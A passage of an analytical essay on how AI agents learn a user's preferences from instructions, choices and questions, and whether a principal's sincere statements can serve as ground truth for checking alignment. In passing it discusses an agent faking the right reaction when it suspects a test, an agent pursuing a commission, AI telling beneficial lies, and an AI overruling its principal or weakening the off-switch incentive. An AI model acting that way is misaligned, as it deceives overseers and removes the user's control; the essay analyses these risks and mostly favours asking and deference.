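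An agent that always predicted each person's most frequent answer could be right more than 70 per cent of the time, depending on how inconsistency is spread among people. It would be right about 81 per cent of the time if all the students were equally changeable, but only about 70 per cent if some never wavered and the rest answered as if tossing a coin. These limits are approximate because the two studies used different people and slightly different questions. Still, much of the agents' apparent error on hard questions probably comes from people's inconsistency, and a three-point gap is larger than it looks when so little room for improvement remains.

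Some of that inconsistency is deliberate. Agranov and Ortoleva also asked questions three times in a row and told the students so, and 71 per cent still gave different answers to at least one. Most of them later said they had done it on purpose, often to hedge. In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), the same researchers describe German university applicants who had to submit several rankings at once, knowing that only one, picked at random, would count. Fourteen per cent ranked the universities inconsistently, although they had no strategic reason to.

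If the renter would happily choose between two flats by tossing a coin, an agent that picks either one has served her well. Scoring the agent on whether its pick matches hers would still mark it wrong half the time.

### Knowing which method suits you

For 46 per cent of people in the lottery experiment, the agent given their choices did better than the agent given their instructions. For 28 per cent, the agent given instructions did better, and for the rest the two agents tied. Luck could produce much the same split, so these figures don't show that a quarter of people should rely on instructions.

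The two agents disagreed on only about three of each person's 13 questions. Whenever they disagreed, one of them had to be right, and the overall gap implies that it was the agent with the choices about 57 per cent of the time. If that rate were the same for everybody, the agent with the instructions would still do better for many people by chance, because each person had so few disagreements. Excluding ties, the agent with the choices would do better for roughly 60 per cent of people, close to the actual figure of 62 per cent.

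Ellis and Huang also asked people which of the two agents should act for them. Leaving out ties, 56 per cent picked the one that turned out better, which is not significantly different from guessing. Always picking the agent based on choices would have been right 62 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that people often don't recognise which method suits them. But if luck largely decided which agent did better, even someone with excellent self-knowledge would have found it hard to pick the better one.

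People's beliefs are clearer evidence of a mistake. Those who opted for their instructions expected them to do better than their choices, but on average the instructions did worse. Those who opted for their choices were right that these would do better, but greatly overestimated by how much. In explaining their decision, 76 per cent of people mentioned how capable the AI was, and only 49 per cent mentioned how well they could communicate.

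### Reasons that change the preference

Describing a preference can also change it, at least if the person has to give reasons.

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In the version that Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel use for teaching, one experimenter throws away the written reasons, and a second, who doesn't know who gave reasons, collects anonymous ratings. People therefore have little to gain by making their ratings match what they wrote.

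In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Again, those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion, and so did a group who evaluated every attribute of every course. If an agent sends the renter a long form about kitchens, storage and water pressure before showing her any flats, the form may have a similar effect.

The weak point in both studies is that they use experts as the standard. A student who prefers a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, accepted this objection and instead looked at whether people were happy with their own choices.

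The researchers showed 43 female students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, including a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All the students then rated the posters and were unexpectedly offered one to take home. The experimenter left the room while they chose, and the posters were rolled up with the blank side out, so the students had no need to impress her.

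Twenty of the 21 students who had not given reasons (95 per cent) took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64 per cent). About 25 days later, another experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and would keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The students who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied.

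Wilson and colleagues explain this as a temporary change in what people weigh. Someone may like a Monet without knowing why. When she has to give reasons, she writes what is easiest to say, perhaps that haystacks are dull, and briefly adopts the opinion that her reasons support. A few weeks later, she judges the poster she chose as she normally would and regrets her choice. Consistent with this account, students who gave reasons liked their poster as much as the other students did on the day they chose it.

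Even the students who gave reasons and still took a painting seem to have been less satisfied afterwards than those who took one without giving reasons, which fits less neatly with the other results. They might have picked the wrong painting, but giving reasons may also have made them more critical of whatever they chose. The groups are too small to tell. The main result is fragile too, since the difference in choices depends on a few students.

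Later research offers some support. In 1999, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine also found that people who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts. But they used a different task, so their result can't confirm how large the effect is with posters, or whether people regret their choices. The effect seems to depend on how much people know. In an earlier study by Wilson and two colleagues, giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot. The renter has rented three times before, so giving reasons may sway her less than it would a student choosing a poster.

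In the lottery experiment, people wrote their instructions before making the choices used as the test. If writing changed what they wanted, it probably moved them towards what they had just written. That would have helped the agent with the instructions, but that agent still did worse.

The renter's agent could reduce the risk by asking her to choose between a few flats before asking for her reasons. If she explains at length why she loves exposed brick and then wants to sign the lease on a brick-walled flat that afternoon, the agent might suggest she look again in a day or two.

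### Instructions, examples and questions

Lotteries are a favourable case for learning preferences from choices, because everything that matters about a lottery is on the screen. Choices between flats can't reveal a preference about a feature that is the same in every flat. If no flat on the list allows cats, the renter's choices won't show that she plans to get one, but she can easily tell the agent. Instructions are also the obvious way to state firm limits, such as a maximum rent.

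Describing preferences in words has worked well for some purposes. Ellis and Huang cite an experiment by Rusak and colleagues (2025) in which language models turned people's descriptions of the jobs they wanted into numerical preferences, which improved the matching of people to jobs. But a flat has many more attributes than a lottery, and a long list of trade-offs is hard to write down. It isn't clear whether words would work better or worse for flats than for lotteries.

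The agent could also ask questions. In research that Ellis and Huang review, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) found that people convey their preferences better when a language model can respond and ask for more. Huang, Marmolejo-Cossío and colleagues (2025) used language models in auctions to help decide which choices to ask people about. Ellis and Huang didn't test an agent that asks questions, so their experiment can't rank all three methods. But it suggests that such an agent should ask her to trade one thing for another, as in "Would you take this flat at £1,150 or that darker one at £1,000?", rather than ask an easy question that almost everyone answers in the same way, such as "Would you like more light?"

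| Method | What it conveys well | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Free instructions | Firm limits and unusual needs | People leave things out, and giving reasons may shift the preference |
| Example choices | Trade-offs between things that vary | They miss whatever the options don't include, and close choices are inconsistent |
| Questions from the agent | Whatever it is most unsure about | It has to know what to ask, and the wording may shape the answer |

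The AI-written instructions suggest a way to combine the three. The agent could watch the renter make a few hard choices, write a short description of what she seems to want, and ask her to correct it. She might notice that it leaves out the cat. But she might accept a wrong description, as people in the choice blindness experiments defended answers they had never given. So the agent should use the corrected description to predict her next few choices. If the predictions get worse, something in the description is probably wrong.

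An agent won't necessarily make good use of extra information. When the researchers gave Claude both the instructions and the choices, it did slightly worse than with the choices alone, because it followed the instructions about two-thirds of the time when the two conflicted. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions about half the time in those cases, and did as well with both as with the choices alone. Ellis and Huang suspect that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

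Neither source should automatically take priority in these cases, because the choices were right only about 57 per cent of the time. Again, the agent would do better to show the renter the conflict and let her decide.

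## Whether a sincere statement can be the ground truth for checking an AI

When the renter's words and choices conflict, the agent can ask her which to follow. Someone checking the agent may have to score hundreds of its decisions, and she can't go back over them all. The obvious record to score them against is what she said she wanted. The argument against using it runs as follows:

1. To check whether an AI is aligned with its principal, an examiner needs to know what the principal actually intends.
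2. The usual record of that is the principal's own statement.
3. Sincere statements can be wrong.
4. So an AI can match the statement and miss the intention, and passing the check does not establish that it is aligned.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of any check that scores an AI's decisions one by one, but an examiner could also test what an AI is trying to do. Suppose the two agents that sent the renter the same bright flats, one because she asked for light and the other for a commission, are both told that she now works nights and sleeps until four. An agent trying to serve her should at least ask whether she still wants big windows, while the one after a commission has no reason to change its list. The examiner only needs to know that the news should matter to anyone trying to help her. But the test is rough, and an agent that suspected it was being tested could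 fake the right reaction.

The second premise holds for instructions to an agent, but developers who train models often use a different record, the raters' clicks. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, describes a process in which a developer writes down how a model should behave, raters follow pages of instructions to judge its answers, and training turns their judgements into behaviour. Outsiders can rarely check whether the resulting behaviour matches the developer's document. Raters' preferences also drift during and after the work, so a developer who keeps training on old labels may be using preferences the raters no longer have.

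Even when the record is in words, somebody has to interpret it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to give unpopular views. Two researchers who separately coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately on which values people wanted (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two examiners could therefore score the same AI differently from the same statements, even if every statement was accurate.

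The evidence for the third premise is strong for statements about what caused a choice and weaker for statements about trade-offs. The premise hardly applies to orders, which work like Anscombe's shopping list. The premise is only that statements can be wrong, and much depends on how often they are.

The conclusion follows, but "establish" sets a high standard. If the statement is right in 90 per cent of cases and the AI matches it in 95 per cent, the AI must be right in at least 85 per cent, however the errors are distributed. A record with some mistakes would also expose an AI that openly worked against its principal, like the paperclip-making AI that Christiano described on AXRP as the stereotypical bad case. It is much less useful for telling a good AI from a slightly better one.

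### When the AI is right more often than the statement

Suppose that every case offers two options, and the renter truly wants one of them. Her statement picks the right one 90 per cent of the time and the AI picks it 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 cases, the average result is this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement right | 855 | 45 |
| Statement wrong | 95 | 5 |

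The top left figure is 0.90 × 0.95 × 1,000, and the others are calculated the same way. The AI and the statement disagree in 45 + 95 = 140 cases, or 14 per cent. The statement is wrong in 95 of those 140, about 68 per cent. An examiner who treats the statement as ground truth will count all 140 as the AI's mistakes and give it a score of 86 per cent. An AI that copies the statement will score 100 per cent and still miss what she wants in 10 per cent of cases. If the examiner has to choose between the two AIs, the one that copies will be chosen, although it is wrong more often.

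On these assumptions, even a perfect AI would score only 90 per cent, because it would depart from the statement whenever the statement was wrong. A score well above that would suggest that the AI had learned to reproduce her mistakes. An examiner who knew how accurate the statement was could even correct for it. If a is the AI's true accuracy, its score is

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

so a score of 86 per cent means an accuracy of 95 per cent. But to find out how accurate the statement is, the examiner would need a better record of what she wants, and could then score the AI against that instead.

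When the AI and the statement disagree, the statement is more likely to be wrong only if the AI is more accurate. If the statement is right 90 per cent of the time, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the two disagree in 26 per cent of cases, and the statement is wrong in only 31 per cent of those. Whether the errors are independent matters less. If the AI is instead right 95 per cent of the time and all its errors fall in cases where the statement is also wrong, the two disagree in just 5 per cent of cases, and the statement is wrong in all of them. If their errors never coincide, they disagree in 15 per cent of cases, and the statement is wrong in two-thirds of those. A model trained on people's statements probably shares many of their mistakes, which would raise its score without making it more accurate.

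The 90 per cent figure is invented. The experiments on self-knowledge can't provide a real one, because they mostly compare people's statements with their choices, which can also be mistaken.

The example's most important assumption is that a true intention exists apart from the statement. Suppose that in 200 of the 1,000 cases the renter has no preference until someone asks, and her answer settles the matter. An AI guessing beforehand will differ from her in about 100 of these cases, and she can't be wrong in any of them. In the other 800 cases, the two disagree 112 times, and the statement is wrong in 76. The statement is then wrong in 76 of all 212 disagreements, or 36 per cent. So the original result reverses if a fifth of her preferences are formed only when someone asks. Consistency tests might identify some of these cases, but not all.

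### The principal's word as an authority

One reply to the argument is that the renter's statement serves to authorise something, not to describe her mind. A patient who refuses an operation may be mistaken about what she wants, but the surgeon still must not operate. Likewise, a tenant who signs a lease for a silly reason has still signed it. On this view the first premise is false, because the examiner needs to know what the principal has authorised, and she authorises it by saying so.

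In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argues that a person helping a friend should defer if the friend has heard their argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too eager to interfere. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, the philosopher Yonatan Shemmer (2011) argues that advice from someone better informed must be justifiable, in principle, to the person receiving it, or at least to somebody she has good reason to trust. Otherwise it is an imposition rather than advice.

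This seems right about what an agent may do, but it doesn't fully explain how to judge how well the agent has done. The agent that books the cheapest flight with an extremely long layover has followed its instructions, but the traveller still has good reason to complain. Yudkowsky also doesn't extend his rule about friends to very powerful helpers. In his example, a hunter-gatherer, Fred, has a genie that warns him his wish is dangerous and then grants it because he insists. Yudkowsky doesn't think giving Fred such a genie would help him.

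An examiner could keep two scores, one for whether the agent stayed within what the renter authorised and one for whether it served her well. Her statement is the natural ground truth for the first score, but the original argument still applies to the second.

### Words and choices as evidence

A second view is that the statement is evidence of what the principal wants, and that the examiner should weigh it together with the principal's past choices. Suppose the renter's statement is right 90 per cent of the time and her past choices indicate the right option 80 per cent of the time, again with independent errors and two options. When the two agree, they are right 97 per cent of the time, and when they conflict, the statement is right 69 per cent of the time. The examiner could score the agent automatically where they agree and review the rest by hand. Dropping the rest would be a mistake,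 because those cases probably include most of the hard trade-offs.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who ignores what people say and looks only at what they do can't work out what they want without extra assumptions. They divide a person into a reward function, which scores how much she wants each thing, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes her biases. The observer sees only the actions, and for any set of wants, there is some planner that would produce exactly those actions.

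The renter's old leases, for example, fit someone who loves low rent and is good at finding it. They also fit someone who loves light but is very bad at choosing flats, or someone who hates low rent but always does the opposite of what she wants.

The formula that turned her decision weights into choices shows how the last of these is possible. With her fitted weights and a β of 5, she had an 80 per cent chance of taking flat A. Reversing the signs of β and every weight leaves that chance unchanged, because the minus signs cancel. The fitting procedure rules out the reversed signs only by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they prefer. Nobody would seriously doubt this assumption about the renter, but it didn't come from her choices.

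More observations wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation wouldn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, the sensible explanation is hardly simpler than one in which the person wants the opposite of everything and picks the actions that least achieve what she wants. One of the simplest explanations is that a person wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.

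They argue that the sensible explanation is longer because it has to describe every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include that difference. This part of the case is plausible but not proven.

An observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake, and no observation can supply them. Asking people which of their own choices were mistakes isn't enough, because their answers vary with things as trivial as the order of the questions. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

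Typing a message is also an action, so the same problem applies to the renter's statement. To treat it as evidence, an examiner has to assume that people who say they want light usually do. People make this modest assumption about each other every day. The proof shows that nobody can infer what people want from behaviour without assumptions, but it leaves open how well someone could infer it from words and choices together, given a few sensible assumptions.

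*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how the assumption that people want whatever they choose can fail. A party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips may be hoping that somebody takes the bowl away, even though the host could conclude that the guest would like more. The paper models people scrolling through an online platform in a similar way. After each item, an impulsive "system 1" may go straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, a reflective "system 2" decides whether to stay.

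Let q be the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more, and p the chance that impulse takes over. The reflective side wants an average of 1/(1 − q) items. The person actually sees an average of

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose the renter is scrolling through flats on an app, and q is 0.9, so she wants to see ten. Each of those ten is worth 3 to her, and any others are worth nothing. Every listing she looks at takes time she values at 1.

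| Chance that impulse takes over | Listings she sees | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 11 | 19 |
| 90% | 19 | 11 |
| 95% | 29 | 1 |

If the app's designers treat time spent as a sign of what she wants, they will see steady improvement down the whole table. Slightly beyond the last row, a visit is no longer worth it to her, and she stops opening the app.

Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones, and acknowledge that this is a choice. It won't always be the right one, since someone's careful plans may reflect what her friends expect, while her late-night browsing may be what she enjoys. But platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues sensibly suggest using surveys to find out when to trust the clicks. If people who stay longer are also more satisfied, longer visits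 are probably a good sign. The renter's agent could occasionally ask her whether she was glad to have spent the evening looking at flats, and rely less on her late-night taps if she says no.

### What she would want if she knew more

A third view is that the standard should be what the principal would want if better informed. In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Peter Railton (2003) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, which people often can't detect by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus, who knows every relevant fact about the first and reasons without error. Something is good for Lonnie, roughly, if Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want it if he were in Lonnie's position. In this case, that is clear fluids. Lonnie is right that he craves milk, so more accurate introspection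 wouldn't help him.

Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction between a person's decision and his "volition". Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky's larger proposal was that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought faster. His idea of distance is more useful for a single principal. The distance from what someone wants now is short to what she would readily accept once somebody explained it, medium to what she would accept only after long education and argument, and long to what she couldn't understand.

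Shemmer reviews several objections to views of this kind. The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argue that nobody could be fully informed, because that would mean knowing from the inside what many incompatible lives are like, all at once. Shemmer adds that becoming informed may change a person in ways the facts don't require. Someone's informed self might, for example, reasonably convert to a religion and want his present self to convert too, but his present self would have no good reason to do so. Railton was also defining what is good for a person, not what she intends.

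A more practical difficulty is that an examiner cannot interview Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie. *On the limits of idealized values* discusses the view that a person's idealised attitudes are what make something valuable for her, which leaves nothing further to check those attitudes against. An examiner can only guess what the renter would want with full information, and the AI can make the same kind of guess.

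When the extrapolation is short, though, someone can test the guess by telling Fred where the diamond is and asking him again. The renter can visit a flat at rush hour, hear the traffic, and say whether she still wants it. The record is then another sincere statement, made with better information. This kind of test is probably the most usable part of the idea.

Railton expects people to be better judges of their own interests than outsiders, other things being equal, because they learn from experience. In his example, Lonnie happens to buy some 7-Up, feels better, and after several trips comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. By then, what he says he wants is a good guide to his interests, even if he never understands why he wants it and his explanation is worthless.

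### Aspirations and habits

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues for the fourth view, that AI should follow the values people aspire to and not the ones their behaviour reveals. People say they want accurate and honest answers, but they tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan therefore want developers to train AI to be competent, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no user's approval can override. An examiner can check each of these against something other than approval. A business plan, for example, can be scored by whether the business survives.

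This avoids the second premise for part of the check, since nobody needs to ask the renter whether the agent told her the correct rent. But it doesn't show what she wants. Kazeev and Phan accept that the user's goal decides which outcome counts, and that people may legitimately make different trade-offs. They are mainly concerned with preferences that developers combine from many people, not with serving one person. To weigh light against rent, the agent still has to rely on the renter's words and choices.

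It would also be risky to favour her aspirations every time. She says she wants light but habitually takes the cheapest flat. Thrift may be a habit she would like to break. Or she may have picked up her talk of light from her friends, in which case the habit is the better guide. The agent can't tell which is true just from knowing that one is an aspiration and the other a habit.

Kazeev and Phan warn that an AI scored only on outcomes would learn to tell beneficial lies, such as overstating a treatment's chances so that a patient keeps taking it. They therefore treat honesty as a limit that good outcomes can't override. They point out that an AI built on Yudkowsky's plan might tell such a lie if it concluded that idealised people would approve. An examiner therefore has good reason to test honesty separately, whichever record of the principal's wants they use.

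### When the AI claims to know better

If an AI is allowed to set aside the renter's statement, it becomes hard to show that the AI is wrong. If she objects to a flat, the AI can treat her objection as another mistake she has made about herself. An AI that understands her better than she understands herself and an AI that has badly misread her could both respond this way, so she couldn't easily tell which one she had.

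Game theory offers a more formal version of the worry. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once or give a human the chance to switch it off. It has a reason to give the human that chance if the human is somewhat rational and the robot is unsure what the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that this reason weakens when the robot is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational. An AI that had read only the experiments on confabulation, and was sure of its own model of people, would be in a similar position.

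*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. But the robot performs worse if it is wrong about what people care about or how rational they are, and the paper recommends erring on the side of obedience.

An AI can also ask the renter about a disagreement between its answer and her statement. Suppose it does this for every disagreement in the earlier 1,000 cases, where her statement is right 900 times. She corrects half of her real mistakes, but the AI also talks her out of a tenth of the answers that she had right and it had wrong. The table shows how many cases end with what she actually wants.

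| | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the statement | 900 | 900 |
| Query every disagreement | 943 | 922 |
| Overrule the statement | 950 | 800 |

Asking achieves most of what overruling would if the AI is good, and it still helps a little if the AI is poor, whereas overruling with a poor AI does a lot of damage. Asking therefore looks much safer, since the renter and the examiner may not know which kind of AI they have.

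The figures for how she responds are invented. If the poorer AI talked her out of more than about 22 per cent of her correct answers, its questions would leave her worse off than if it had asked nothing. This could happen, because people in the choice blindness experiments readily defended options they had turned down. The AI should therefore present both options neutrally, without first offering its own theory of what she really wants. Asking about 140 disagreements would also exhaust her, so the AI would have to ask only about the ones that matter.

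As a further safeguard, Yudkowsky suggests demanding much less evidence for holding back than for going ahead. If the agent suspects the renter will regret a flat, it can reasonably warn her before she signs. To sign for a different flat, it would need far stronger evidence that she would thank it later.

### Instructions and reasons

How much her mistakes about herself matter also depends on what the agent has to do with her statement. Suppose she writes, "Book me a viewing at Mill Road at eleven on Saturday, because it's so bright." She may be wrong about why she likes the place, but the agent can still book the viewing, and an examiner can score it on whether it did.

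If she writes instead, "I took my present flat for its light, so find me more like that," the agent has to apply her reason to hundreds of flats she has never seen. If she actually took the flat because it was cheap, the agent's mistakes will mostly be in the same direction. Nearly every flat on a shortlist of 50 could match her statement perfectly and still be too expensive for her, whereas unrelated slips might produce only a handful of odd choices. The wrong reason does harm mostly when the agent has to trade light against price, since a flat that is both cheaper and brighter than another is the right choice under either reason.

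In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. In fact Fred hates Steve, and his stated reason is a rationalisation. No decent helper would carry out the order in any case, but an AI that took Fred's reason as a general policy would also target other people who hurt people, even though Fred has never thought of harming them.

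The line between instructions and reasons isn't always sharp. If somebody else takes the Mill Road flat on Friday, the agent has to find a substitute, and her reason for wanting that flat then matters. A reason can also help someone correct a mistaken instruction. If Fred says he wants box A because the diamond is in it, a helper who knows the diamond is in box B can point him there.

Each click that developers collect for RLHF is a verdict on one pair of answers, with no reason attached, but the reward model has to generalize from it to answers that nobody has rated. That requires a guess about why the rater preferred one answer. Given the choice blindness experiments, asking raters to explain their choices looks like a poor remedy.

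So the renter's statement is a fair ground truth for whether the agent carried out a specific instruction. When the agent has to apply her stated reason to new cases, the examiner would do better to show her a sample of those cases and ask what she thinks of each. The most informative are pairs of flats where her stated reason favours one and her past choices favour the other, such as a bright flat at £1,150 and a darker one at £1,000. If she keeps choosing the darker flat, the examiner shouldn't mark the agent down for starting to doubt what she said about light.
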